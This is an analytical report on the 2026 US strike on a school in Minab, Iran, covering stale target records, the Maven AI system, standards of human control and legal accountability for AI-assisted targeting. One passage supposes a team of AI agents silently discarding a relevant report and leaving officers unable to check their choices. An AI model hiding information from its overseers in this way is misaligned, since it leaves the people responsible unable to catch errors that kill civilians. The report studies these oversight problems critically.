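The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were taken down, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink, and the school had an online presence going back years.

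The number of dead is still uncertain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, though many accounts describe the school as a girls' school. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead. Higher figures come mostly from Iranian state media, which outlets have quoted as reporting 168 dead, at least 175 dead, or 168 children and 14 adults. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

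The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the mistake was in identifying what it was.

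Early accounts differed on what the planners thought the building was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one source said the approved target was a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Within two weeks, news reports agreed that the target came from an old record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the naval base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that listing to produce coordinates without checking it against current images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all feasible precautions.

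#### The note and the warnings

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool did not connect to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

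Another allegation is harder to excuse than what seems like bad luck spread over many people and years. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that the databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

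If that is true, the commanders knew that some of their information was too old to trust, even though they may not have known that this building was a school. Little prevented them from checking. The system reportedly proposed about 1,000 targets on the first day, and 13 analysts could have checked that many in the week before the war, spending half an hour on each. Half an hour with a recent satellite image would probably have been enough to identify the school.

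CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting, the optional check by the intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

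A military lawyer might not have caught the mistake either. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same DIA listing would have found nothing wrong. The planners, the lawyers and the software could all have identified the building as a military target, but this would not have confirmed the listing, because all three would have relied on it.

#### What Maven added

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a shared picture of the battlefield in the Iran war, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and drafted plans of attack (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). People disagree about whether Maven contributed to the strike on the school.

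*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike. In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the Maven software, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to their account, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. They said that some CENTCOM staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that the software had cut the work of drawing up a target list from hours to minutes.

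A month later, Bloomberg reported that, according to the unpublished findings, flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and overreliance on AI were to blame. That summary comes through Crust News, an outlet openly hostile to the administration. The claims about Maven's role in this strike come from unnamed sources, and the public has no document to check them against.

The accounts from March and September conflict less than they seem to. In both, the false information came from people who had not updated a database, and nobody has reported that an image model misidentified the playground as a naval base. The alleged "overreliance on AI" would also be a human error, because it means that people trusted a recommendation too much.

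Maven may have made no difference, since an officer drawing up the list by hand might have copied the same listing. No machine learning was involved when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. But an officer who spends several hours on a list has more chances to notice something odd than one who receives it in minutes. A recommendation also looks like a second opinion when it comes from a system that is supposed to have combined every available source. Just Security suggests that Maven may have passed on the old listing "with a false aura of analytical confidence". If staff assumed that Maven would have flagged a problem, this was an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

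The inquiry could establish how much difference this made. Logs would show how long anyone had the school's file open, whether the warning about old data appeared on the same screen as Maven's recommendation, and how many of that day's recommendations staff rejected. If they rejected almost none, they were probably not checking.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, criticise the public debate for focusing on whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. They seem right that this question is too narrow, because even if no AI system made that mistake, Maven may have made it easier for everyone to skip the check before the strike.

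#### The specialists who did not look

After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon created a programme to reduce civilian deaths, with specialists at the combatant commands to consider who might be in or near a target. According to Bloomberg's sources, none of these specialists assessed the school before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

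Eleven Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in April that he had cut these staff at the commands "by more than 90 percent" over the objections of senior officers, as The Standing's *Senate Democrats open investigation into Hegseth's dismantling of the military's civilian-harm protection* (2026) reports. The senators are his political opponents, but the Pentagon's inspector general also documented losses in an evaluation completed in May, which Congressman Crow and Senator Warren cite in a later letter to Hegseth about the programme.

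A full team might not have saved the school. Somebody would have had to send the file to the specialists, who might have relied on the same DIA listing. But their job would have been to look for civilians, and they would not have been under pressure to fill a target list. Whatever the inquiry concludes about this strike, Hegseth is answerable for removing them because he could foresee that fewer people would be looking for civilians.

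#### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two within a week, and their work indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

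An American official told CNN that a general from outside CENTCOM was conducting a separate investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage. But one of Cohen's sources said the military could have done both. The general submitted his findings to CENTCOM in April. The official said the delay since then was because the failures, which went back years and involved many possible missteps, needed further examination. Meanwhile, Cohen's sources said, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, though commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

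In a letter dated 13 July, 25 Democrats asked for the complete report, an unclassified public version and a plan to prevent a repetition (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the US government rejected. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections.

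As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the report or said when it would, and none of these accounts had identified anyone the military had disciplined. The head of the DIA lost his job in 2025, but that was after his agency contradicted President Trump about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. By comparison, CENTCOM announced disciplinary measures within seven months of the strike on the hospital in Kunduz.

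Much of the delay seems unrelated to machine learning. The investigators could interview the people involved, and by all accounts they traced the error to particular records, warnings and decisions, but officials have not released the results.

#### What Central Command changed

CENTCOM changed its methods before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military also uses more open-source information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

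These changes address the right problem. A program that compared the target list with an online map might well have identified the school, just as a simple comparison with the no-strike list would have identified the hospital in Kunduz. Software is good at this sort of check because its accuracy doesn't drop after hundreds of buildings.

Two weaknesses remain. Maven cannot correct the official database, so unless somebody fixes each bad entry by hand, the next list may contain it again. A flag is also only another warning, and if commanders bypassed the warnings they had in February, they could bypass these too unless the procedure requires them to record and sign a reason.

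To find out whether the changes work, the Pentagon would have to count wrong targets over many strikes before and after making them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because other things about the air campaign may have changed at the same time. But anyone who claims that the software protects civilians should be able to show that harm fell somewhere it was used.

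### Standards for the human part

Governments and researchers have proposed several standards for what a person must contribute to an attack. The Minab strike is a useful test of these standards because people approved the target and the check still failed.

#### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In June 2026 the president ordered a revision, which was due by early September.

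The directive's 2023 wording requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment. A weapon meets this requirement even if they don't do so in a particular strike. Other parts of the directive require training, clear controls and appropriate care by those who authorise an attack. But the 2023 wording sets no minimum time for review or maximum age for the evidence.

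The missiles at Minab flew to coordinates that officers had produced and a commander had approved, so people had plenty of room to exercise judgment over the weapon's use. Maven recommended the site, but it is arguably outside the directive because it is not a weapon. The strike could therefore have fully complied with the standard.

The officials who kept the phrase vague are partly right, since a ship defending itself against missiles can't wait for people to discuss each one. That justifies setting different minimums for different situations, but a planned attack on a building should still have one.

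#### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments and campaigners have since adopted it. The group says such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly, with two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the reasons that matter, such as the presence of children. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for the result.

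The tracking condition clearly failed at Minab, because the target list did not change even after an analyst noticed that the building had become a school. The tracing condition may have held, if senior commanders knew that the data were old and understood the risk of using them. This standard therefore correctly implies that nobody had proper control over the strike, even though people approved it, while still allowing people to be blamed.

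Governments have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires, which weakens it as a standard. A minister can call 20 seconds of review meaningful without clearly contradicting any text. More specific commitments have begun to appear. Kahn and colleagues quote a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under it, states should train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to detect and correct this bias. Training can help, but the staff at CENTCOM would still have had an old photograph.

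#### Meaningful human command

Another proposal moves the human decision earlier. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, has argued for "meaningful human command", in which commanders authorise a machine's actions in advance through a detailed written directive. She models the directive on the instructions patients leave about their medical care in case they can no longer decide. The commander deliberates while there is time, and the machine then acts within the directive's limits, too fast for any person to supervise.

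An advance directive could have helped at Minab. In January, a commander could have barred the software from recommending any fixed target without an image from the past 90 days. The images behind the school's listing were reportedly seven years old, so the software would have blocked it unless someone overrode the rule, and that person's name would have been recorded. A rule like this takes little effort and doesn't rely on an alert reviewer.

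A directive is less useful when nobody can write the rule beforehand. For example, no one can list every way a wounded man might try to surrender. A directive also fails without warning if the machine has false information, since a rule against striking schools doesn't protect a school that the database lists as a naval base.

#### When the system is a team of agents

The software is changing in a way that makes all of these standards harder to meet. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the reports about Minab, according to The Decoder. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, often by using other programs.

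A critic could argue that the use of agents fails every standard. Suppose an officer asks a group of agents for the 50 most valuable targets in a province. The agents choose which databases to search, which reports to discard and how to rank what remains. The officer sees 50 well-written summaries, but not the report that one agent dropped as irrelevant in its 400th step. She is then judging the summaries and hardly judging the targets. She cannot intervene in time, because the agents made the important choices in seconds. Anyone writing an advance directive would have had to foresee choices that arose only as the agents worked. If one agent checks another's work, the two may also share a model and its mistakes, so what looks like a second opinion could mislead her.

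Nobody will read 400 steps for each of 50 targets, which is a strong argument against relying on supervision of the process. An officer can still check some results without knowing how the agents reached them. To check whether a building is a school, she needs a recent picture, a map from another source, half an hour and the power to say no. The argument is stronger when the targets are people, because no photograph shows whether a man is a fighter, and most of the evidence about him would reach her through the agents. An officer with no separate source of evidence cannot provide a real check on such targets, and a commander who counts on her approval as a safeguard should know that.

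## Who can be held responsible in law

Suppose a model searching images of a town flags a long, low building as an arms depot, with a score of 0.87 against a threshold of 0.8. The building was once a warehouse, but it has been a clinic for two years, and lorries deliver oxygen cylinders there at night. An officer looks at the image for six minutes, sees men unloading metal cylinders, and approves the target, and the missile kills 11 patients.

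Several people could have prevented this. A civilian map on the officer's other screen marked the clinic, but she did not open it. Her commander had told the cell to clear 80 targets in each eight-hour shift, which left six minutes per target. He knew from an internal test that about one in ten sites flagged as depots was something else. The staff who ran the test had used pictures from open country and none from towns. Three years earlier, someone at the company that built the model had applied the label "depot" to pictures of several hospitals with loading bays.

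This section assumes that the state has joined the First Additional Protocol and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute, but the ICC can still try their nationals for crimes committed on the territory of a state that has.

### The officer who approved the target

The crime that fits best is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, which the Rome Statute lists alongside a similar crime for attacks on hospitals. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officer directed an attack, that its object was civilians taking no part in the fighting, that she intended them to be its object, and that she knew there was an armed conflict. They would fail to prove that she intended to attack civilians, because she meant to destroy a depot.

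Under Article 30 of the statute, a person is guilty only if she acted with both intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. She has knowledge of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists. The officer was aware of lorries, cylinders and a score, but was not aware of any patients.

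Under article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires, and hers does. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that someone made a very unreasonable one. A mistake about the law would not normally excuse her. If she had known the building was a working clinic but thought clinics were lawful targets, a court could convict her.

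She would have the same defence if a scout with binoculars, rather than the model, had reported the same lorries and she had believed him. The crime is choosing to attack civilians, and someone who makes an honest error has not made that choice. Governments also tend to fear that officers would hesitate to fire on real depots if they could go to prison for every misreading.

The statute makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. That would not cover her either, since she expected to find a few guards.

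Her own army's law could reach further. American military law, for example, punishes neglect of duty as dereliction, and some killings through culpable negligence as manslaughter. If her orders required her to open the map, she would face a serious risk of punishment. If they didn't, and 79 other targets were waiting, her lawyer would argue that the commander was to blame. Armies can also reprimand or demote people without a trial, as the American military did after Kunduz.

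### If she had doubts and went ahead

The law is less settled when an officer suspects that the target may be wrong. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone consciously takes an unjustified risk. Many European legal systems use a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees a harm and accepts it. The result for the officer could depend on whether either is enough:

| What the officer believed | Likely result at the ICC | Likely result if recklessness is enough |
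|---|---|---|
| The building was certainly a depot | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| One depot flag in ten is wrong, and this might be one | Not guilty | Depends on why she did not check |
| The building was probably a clinic, but she preferred not to look | Disputed | Guilty |
| The building was a working clinic | Guilty | Guilty |

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, over the shelling and sniping of civilians. The First Additional Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the judges took the wider view that this includes recklessness, though not negligence. Prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

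The ICC has instead narrowed its reading of article 30 of its statute, which defines the mental element of crimes. In 2007 one panel of its judges held that the article covers a person who sees a risk of harm and accepts it. Later judges rejected this and required near certainty that the harm would follow. Article 22 supports the later reading because it requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

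People who activate an autonomous weapon usually know only that it might hit civilians. Whether they escape responsibility therefore depends heavily on whether the war crime of attacking civilians covers risk-taking, a question Marta Bo examined in a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. Bo, who regards unpunished mistakes as a failure of the law, attributes much of the supposed responsibility gap to how narrowly courts define the crime. On her analysis, courts or governments could reduce the gap by broadening that definition, without changing any software.

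Doing so requires care, because soldiers take risks with civilian lives every day, often lawfully, and the proportionality rule allows for this. A court would need to separate justified risks from unjustified ones. In the clinic case this is easy, because the map was on the next screen and, since a building cannot move, there was time to check it. It would be much harder if someone had been firing rockets from the same street.

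Software may help prosecutors prove what an officer knew. A tested model has a measured error rate, unlike a human scout, and an email reporting that rate to the officer is good evidence that the officer knew it. Reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike matter because they also bear on what the commanders knew.

### The commander who set the pace

Under article 28, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known about them. He is responsible only if he also failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation. "Should have known" is a much less demanding standard than article 30 sets, so command responsibility seems the obvious way to hold a careless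 commander accountable.

But article 28 makes a commander responsible only for crimes his subordinates committed. The officer who approved the clinic as a target committed no crime, and the model cannot commit one because it is not a person. The lower standard therefore does not help the prosecution in this case.

Prosecutors could instead treat the strikes as the commander's own acts. He knew that one depot flag in ten was wrong. If his cell strikes 50 sites flagged as depots in a week without further checks, the chance that all 50 are really depots is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. He can be more than 99% sure that at least one is something else, and if the wrong ones are often homes or clinics, he can be nearly as sure that civilians will die. Prosecutors could argue that he is therefore aware that this "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

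In one sense he is, but a court would probably acquit him. Judges normally consider each attack separately, and in each one he expected to hit a depot. The reasoning needed to convict him would also apply to anyone who ran a long bombing campaign with human analysts. In his work on this kind of "statistical knowledge", the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that knowing an activity will eventually kill someone is usually less culpable than knowing that a particular act will kill a particular person. Otherwise, building a motorway would be as culpable as knowingly killing a particular person, since its builders know that people will eventually die on it.

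A sufficiently inaccurate system might change the result. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered cluster rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured more than 200. His defence argued that there were military targets in the city. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rocket could not hit specific targets at that range, treated this as part of the evidence that he was attacking civilians, and sentenced him to 35 years. A commander who kept striking "depots" identified by a model that was wrong nine times in ten would be in a similar position, which is far from that of a commander whose model is 90% accurate.

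The case against the commander is stronger under the duty to take precautions, which binds whoever plans an attack. He made verification nearly impossible, even though the attack on the building could have waited until the next day. That probably breached the law of war, but the Rome Statute does not make a failure to take precautions a crime in itself, so responsibility for the breach would fall mostly on the state.

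West (2024), a Canadian law professor and former army officer, is more optimistic in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. She argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that the main task is to define what commanders need before they can rely on a system for which they are legally liable. She says they need predictability, training and discipline. She interprets "appropriate care", a phrase in the political declaration that also calls for training against automation bias, as requiring conscious decisions that draw on how the system works, what the user has learned about it, and the particular target and surroundings.

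By that standard the commander did badly, since a quota of 80 targets rules out decisions about each target's surroundings. West seems right that an army could discipline him for it. Her conclusion is harder to accept in criminal law, because article 28 doesn't cover a commander whose subordinates made an honest mistake.

### Errors made years before the strike

The person who labelled pictures of hospitals as depots may have contributed more to the deaths than the officer did. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, credits the law professor Laurie Blank with the phrase "temporal accountability collapse" for this problem. The classification error happens during training, perhaps years before a strike, and by the time someone dies the link to the original human mistake is hard to see.

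An army that kept the training data could often recover that connection. Investigators could find the mislabelled hospitals, correct the labels, retrain the model and score the clinic again. If the score fell from 0.87 to 0.55, below the threshold, the labels very probably made the difference. Training involves some randomness, so investigators should repeat the test several times. They could not run this test if the company had deleted the data.

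Even a perfect reconstruction would probably not lead to a war crimes conviction. The obstacle is again the state of mind, since the labeller was careless about a picture and had no thought of killing anyone. To charge him with assisting a crime, prosecutors would have to show that there was a crime and that he acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The delay would not prevent a prosecution, because the ICC has no time limit.

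Bo has argued in a separate study that programmers can sometimes be held criminally responsible. Her test is whether they could foresee and control the risk that their system would be used in a crime, and she thinks this control can extend from the design stage into the system's use. This test would cover an engineer who deliberately trained a model to flag hospitals, or who knew that it did and helped a commander to exploit it, but not a labeller who made mistakes because of tiredness.

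The testers are in a similar position if they were only careless. If they lied, domestic law may be enough to convict them. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry near Seattle, falsified strength tests on steel castings for US Navy submarines for decades. In 2022 a federal court sentenced her to 30 months in prison for fraud, although prosecutors did not allege that any submarine had failed. A tester who invented accuracy figures for a targeting model could face a similar charge even if no one had died.

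Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a legal review during a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so the duty also covers the early stages. A reviewer who asked how the depot detector performed in towns would have learned that nobody knew. However, the duty belongs to the state, and the protocol provides no penalty for an official who does a poor review. Blank's point is therefore strongest against individual criminal liability. The state had a legal duty years before the strike, and an inquiry can ask for the review file.

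A model may change several times after its review. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), therefore says that states should review any modification that significantly affects how such a system identifies, selects and engages targets. It also calls for measures against bias in data sets. An army that followed both recommendations would have had a good chance of finding the mislabelled hospitals.

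### The company that built the model

If a hospital scanner misread an image because of bad training data, the patient could sue the manufacturer. American courts give military suppliers much more protection. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

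In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The Court reasoned that the government should decide how to balance safety against performance in military equipment, and that juries should not second-guess those decisions in lawsuits against the manufacturer.

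Nobody knows how well this fits machine learning. The army may have approved a contract that required 90% accuracy on a set of test images. It is debatable whether that counts as a precise specification, because the model's behaviour depends on thousands of labels that no officer saw. A lawyer for the patients' families would argue that the army approved only a performance target, and that the mislabelled hospitals were the company's own mistake. The company would reply that the army tested the finished model and accepted it.

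A court might dismiss a lawsuit by victims' families before considering who was at fault. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. Congress had preserved the government's immunity for the combat activities of its forces in wartime, and the judges held that allowing claims against the manufacturers would defeat the purpose of that immunity. Negligence law exists partly to make people more careful, and the judges did not think Congress wanted it to make forces more cautious in battle.

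A developer that delivered what the American military had approved, and disclosed what it knew, would probably owe the clinic's patients nothing. A developer that had found the mislabelled hospitals and kept quiet would have a weaker defence. Contractors sometimes lose in court. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, to pay three former detainees $42 million, but that case was about the abuse of prisoners and took 16 years to reach a verdict.

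Developers can also try to limit in advance what their customers do. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms permitting any lawful use. Officials argued that the law and the Pentagon's own policies already restrained the military, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, saying that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

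The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

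The dispute is about whether a supplier may refuse certain uses, and has little bearing on whether it is legally responsible for a death. Nobody suggested that the law required Anthropic to set its limits. They were promises between a company and a customer, and the victims of a strike would generally have no right to enforce them. The limits would not have applied to the clinic strike anyway, because an officer approved the target, so the system was not a fully autonomous weapon.

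Amodei's warning could still matter in court. Under *Boyle*, a supplier has a stronger defence if it told the government about a danger it knew of. Such a warning also weakens the government's position, because officials can no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable. A developer that publishes its models' failures therefore protects itself and leaves a record of what its customers knew.

### The state

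A state is responsible for breaches by its armed forces, even, under the First Additional Protocol, if they acted against orders. Its responsibility for the clinic strike doesn't depend on whether the officer, the commander or the labels contributed most, and nobody has to prove what the officer or commander intended.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, uses this to argue that the debate about responsibility gaps has focused on the wrong issue. She imagines a base with an automated defence system that identifies threats by whether people carry weapons, come within a set distance and ignore warnings. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base carrying machetes for protection and do not heed the alarms. In one version, a commander asks his sentries for confirmation, gets it and authorises the system to fire. In the other, a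 fully autonomous system fires without human authorisation.

According to Pacholska, the state remains responsible for the effects of autonomous weapons because a commander must always authorise their deployment in accordance with the law of war. If armies ever field weapons that can rewrite their own operating rules, she suggests treating the weapons as agents of the state, much like its officials, so that their actions would still count as the state's conduct.

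The conduct is always attributable to the state, but legal responsibility also requires a breach. Pacholska points out that lawyers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. Some read the rule as purely objective, so that attacking civilians breaks it whatever the attacker believed. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which is absent when the attacker makes a reasonable mistake. She finds modest support for the second reading in practice, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

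If that reading is correct, the villagers' families may have no legal claim against the state, even if a human commander gave the order. Pacholska concludes that the difficulty comes from long-standing flaws in the law of war, not from AI. She seems right, since the same uncertainty would apply if a sentry had fired the gun.

The clinic is an easier case, because the officer's mistake was avoidable. A state that attacks a building marked on a civilian map, with no urgency and after six minutes' work, has almost certainly failed to take feasible precautions. Pacholska notes that when such a failure leads to an unintended attack on civilians, lawyers commonly treat the attack as a breach of distinction as well, and gives Kunduz as an example. The state is therefore probably responsible and owes reparation. If the map had been wrong too, and a week of drone footage had shown only lorries, there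 might be no breach.

The families would then have to find a court that would hear their claim. A state's own courts often refuse to hear claims about combat, foreign courts usually have to respect the state's immunity, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the two governments settled the case before the judges ruled. The patients' families would need their own government to bring such a case, so this route would not help them if that government had fired the missile.

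One exception came in November 2022, when a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for a 2007 bombing that killed civilians in a walled compound in Afghanistan. The state said the compound had been a military target, but it lost largely because it did not adequately explain what information had led its forces to think so. A state that could say only that its software had produced a score of 0.87 might have the same problem, so keeping good records can be in an army's interest.

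More often, governments pay without admitting anything. After the Kunduz strike, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. Some lawyers take such payments as evidence that states do not regard honest mistakes as unlawful. Pacholska calls this argument feeble because states make the same kind of payment for obvious violations.

### Paying without proving fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a way around many of these obstacles. In 2016 she suggested that states should be liable for "war torts", by analogy with the civil wrongs people sue each other for in domestic courts. If an autonomous weapon did something that would be a serious violation of the law of war, the state that used it would have to pay, even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly or been at fault in any other way. In a longer 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm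 in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks and from attacks that didn't involve AI.

Under the later version, the families of the 11 patients would have to show that the state's attack killed the patients. They would not need to know what the officer believed, whose labels were wrong or how the model worked. The model's opacity, secrecy about the software and the dispute over honest mistakes would no longer affect whether the families received compensation.

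Crootof also expects liability to encourage care. Suppose that a state had to pay $500,000 for each civilian death, that one in ten buildings identified as depots but not checked is something else, and that a strike on the wrong building kills five civilians on average. The expected liability for each unchecked strike would be 0.1 × 5 × $500,000 = $250,000, enough to pay for many hours of an analyst's time. But a cruise missile can cost more than $2 million, and a government willing to spend that much on hitting a depot might accept the extra cost and continue to strike without checking.

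A bigger problem is that governments would have to agree to pay compensation, and states that will not accept rules against unlawful harm seem unlikely to volunteer to pay for lawful harm. Someone would also have to decide who fired a particular missile, which may be hard in a war between two armies with similar weapons. And a family could receive compensation without learning why the harm happened. Unless the payment came with an inquiry, an army could settle the clinic claims without correcting the mislabelled hospitals in its training data.

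### What governments agreed in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. According to Robert in den Bosch, chair of the convention's expert group, some states want such rules partly because they see a gap in accountability, as the law of war places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines (quoted in a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint).

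Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November. The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, which the conference did not decide.

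Russia and the United States were the main opponents. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still said at about two in the morning on the last night that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the final wording is consistent with his account.

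Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots as saying that only about a dozen states, including Israel, oppose a binding instrument. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also opposes one and says that the references to human control and judgment in the group's report create no new legal standards. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

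The expert group's December 2025 draft says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and should be considered across the weapon's entire life cycle. Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. They should also provide understandable interfaces and train people in what the weapon can and cannot do.

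Most of this restates existing law, but the reference to the life cycle is useful because it would make it harder for a state to disclaim responsibility for labelling and testing. The draft does not specify which individual is responsible for an honest mistake, does not lower the mental element of any crime, and gives victims no right to compensation or to see the findings of an internal investigation.

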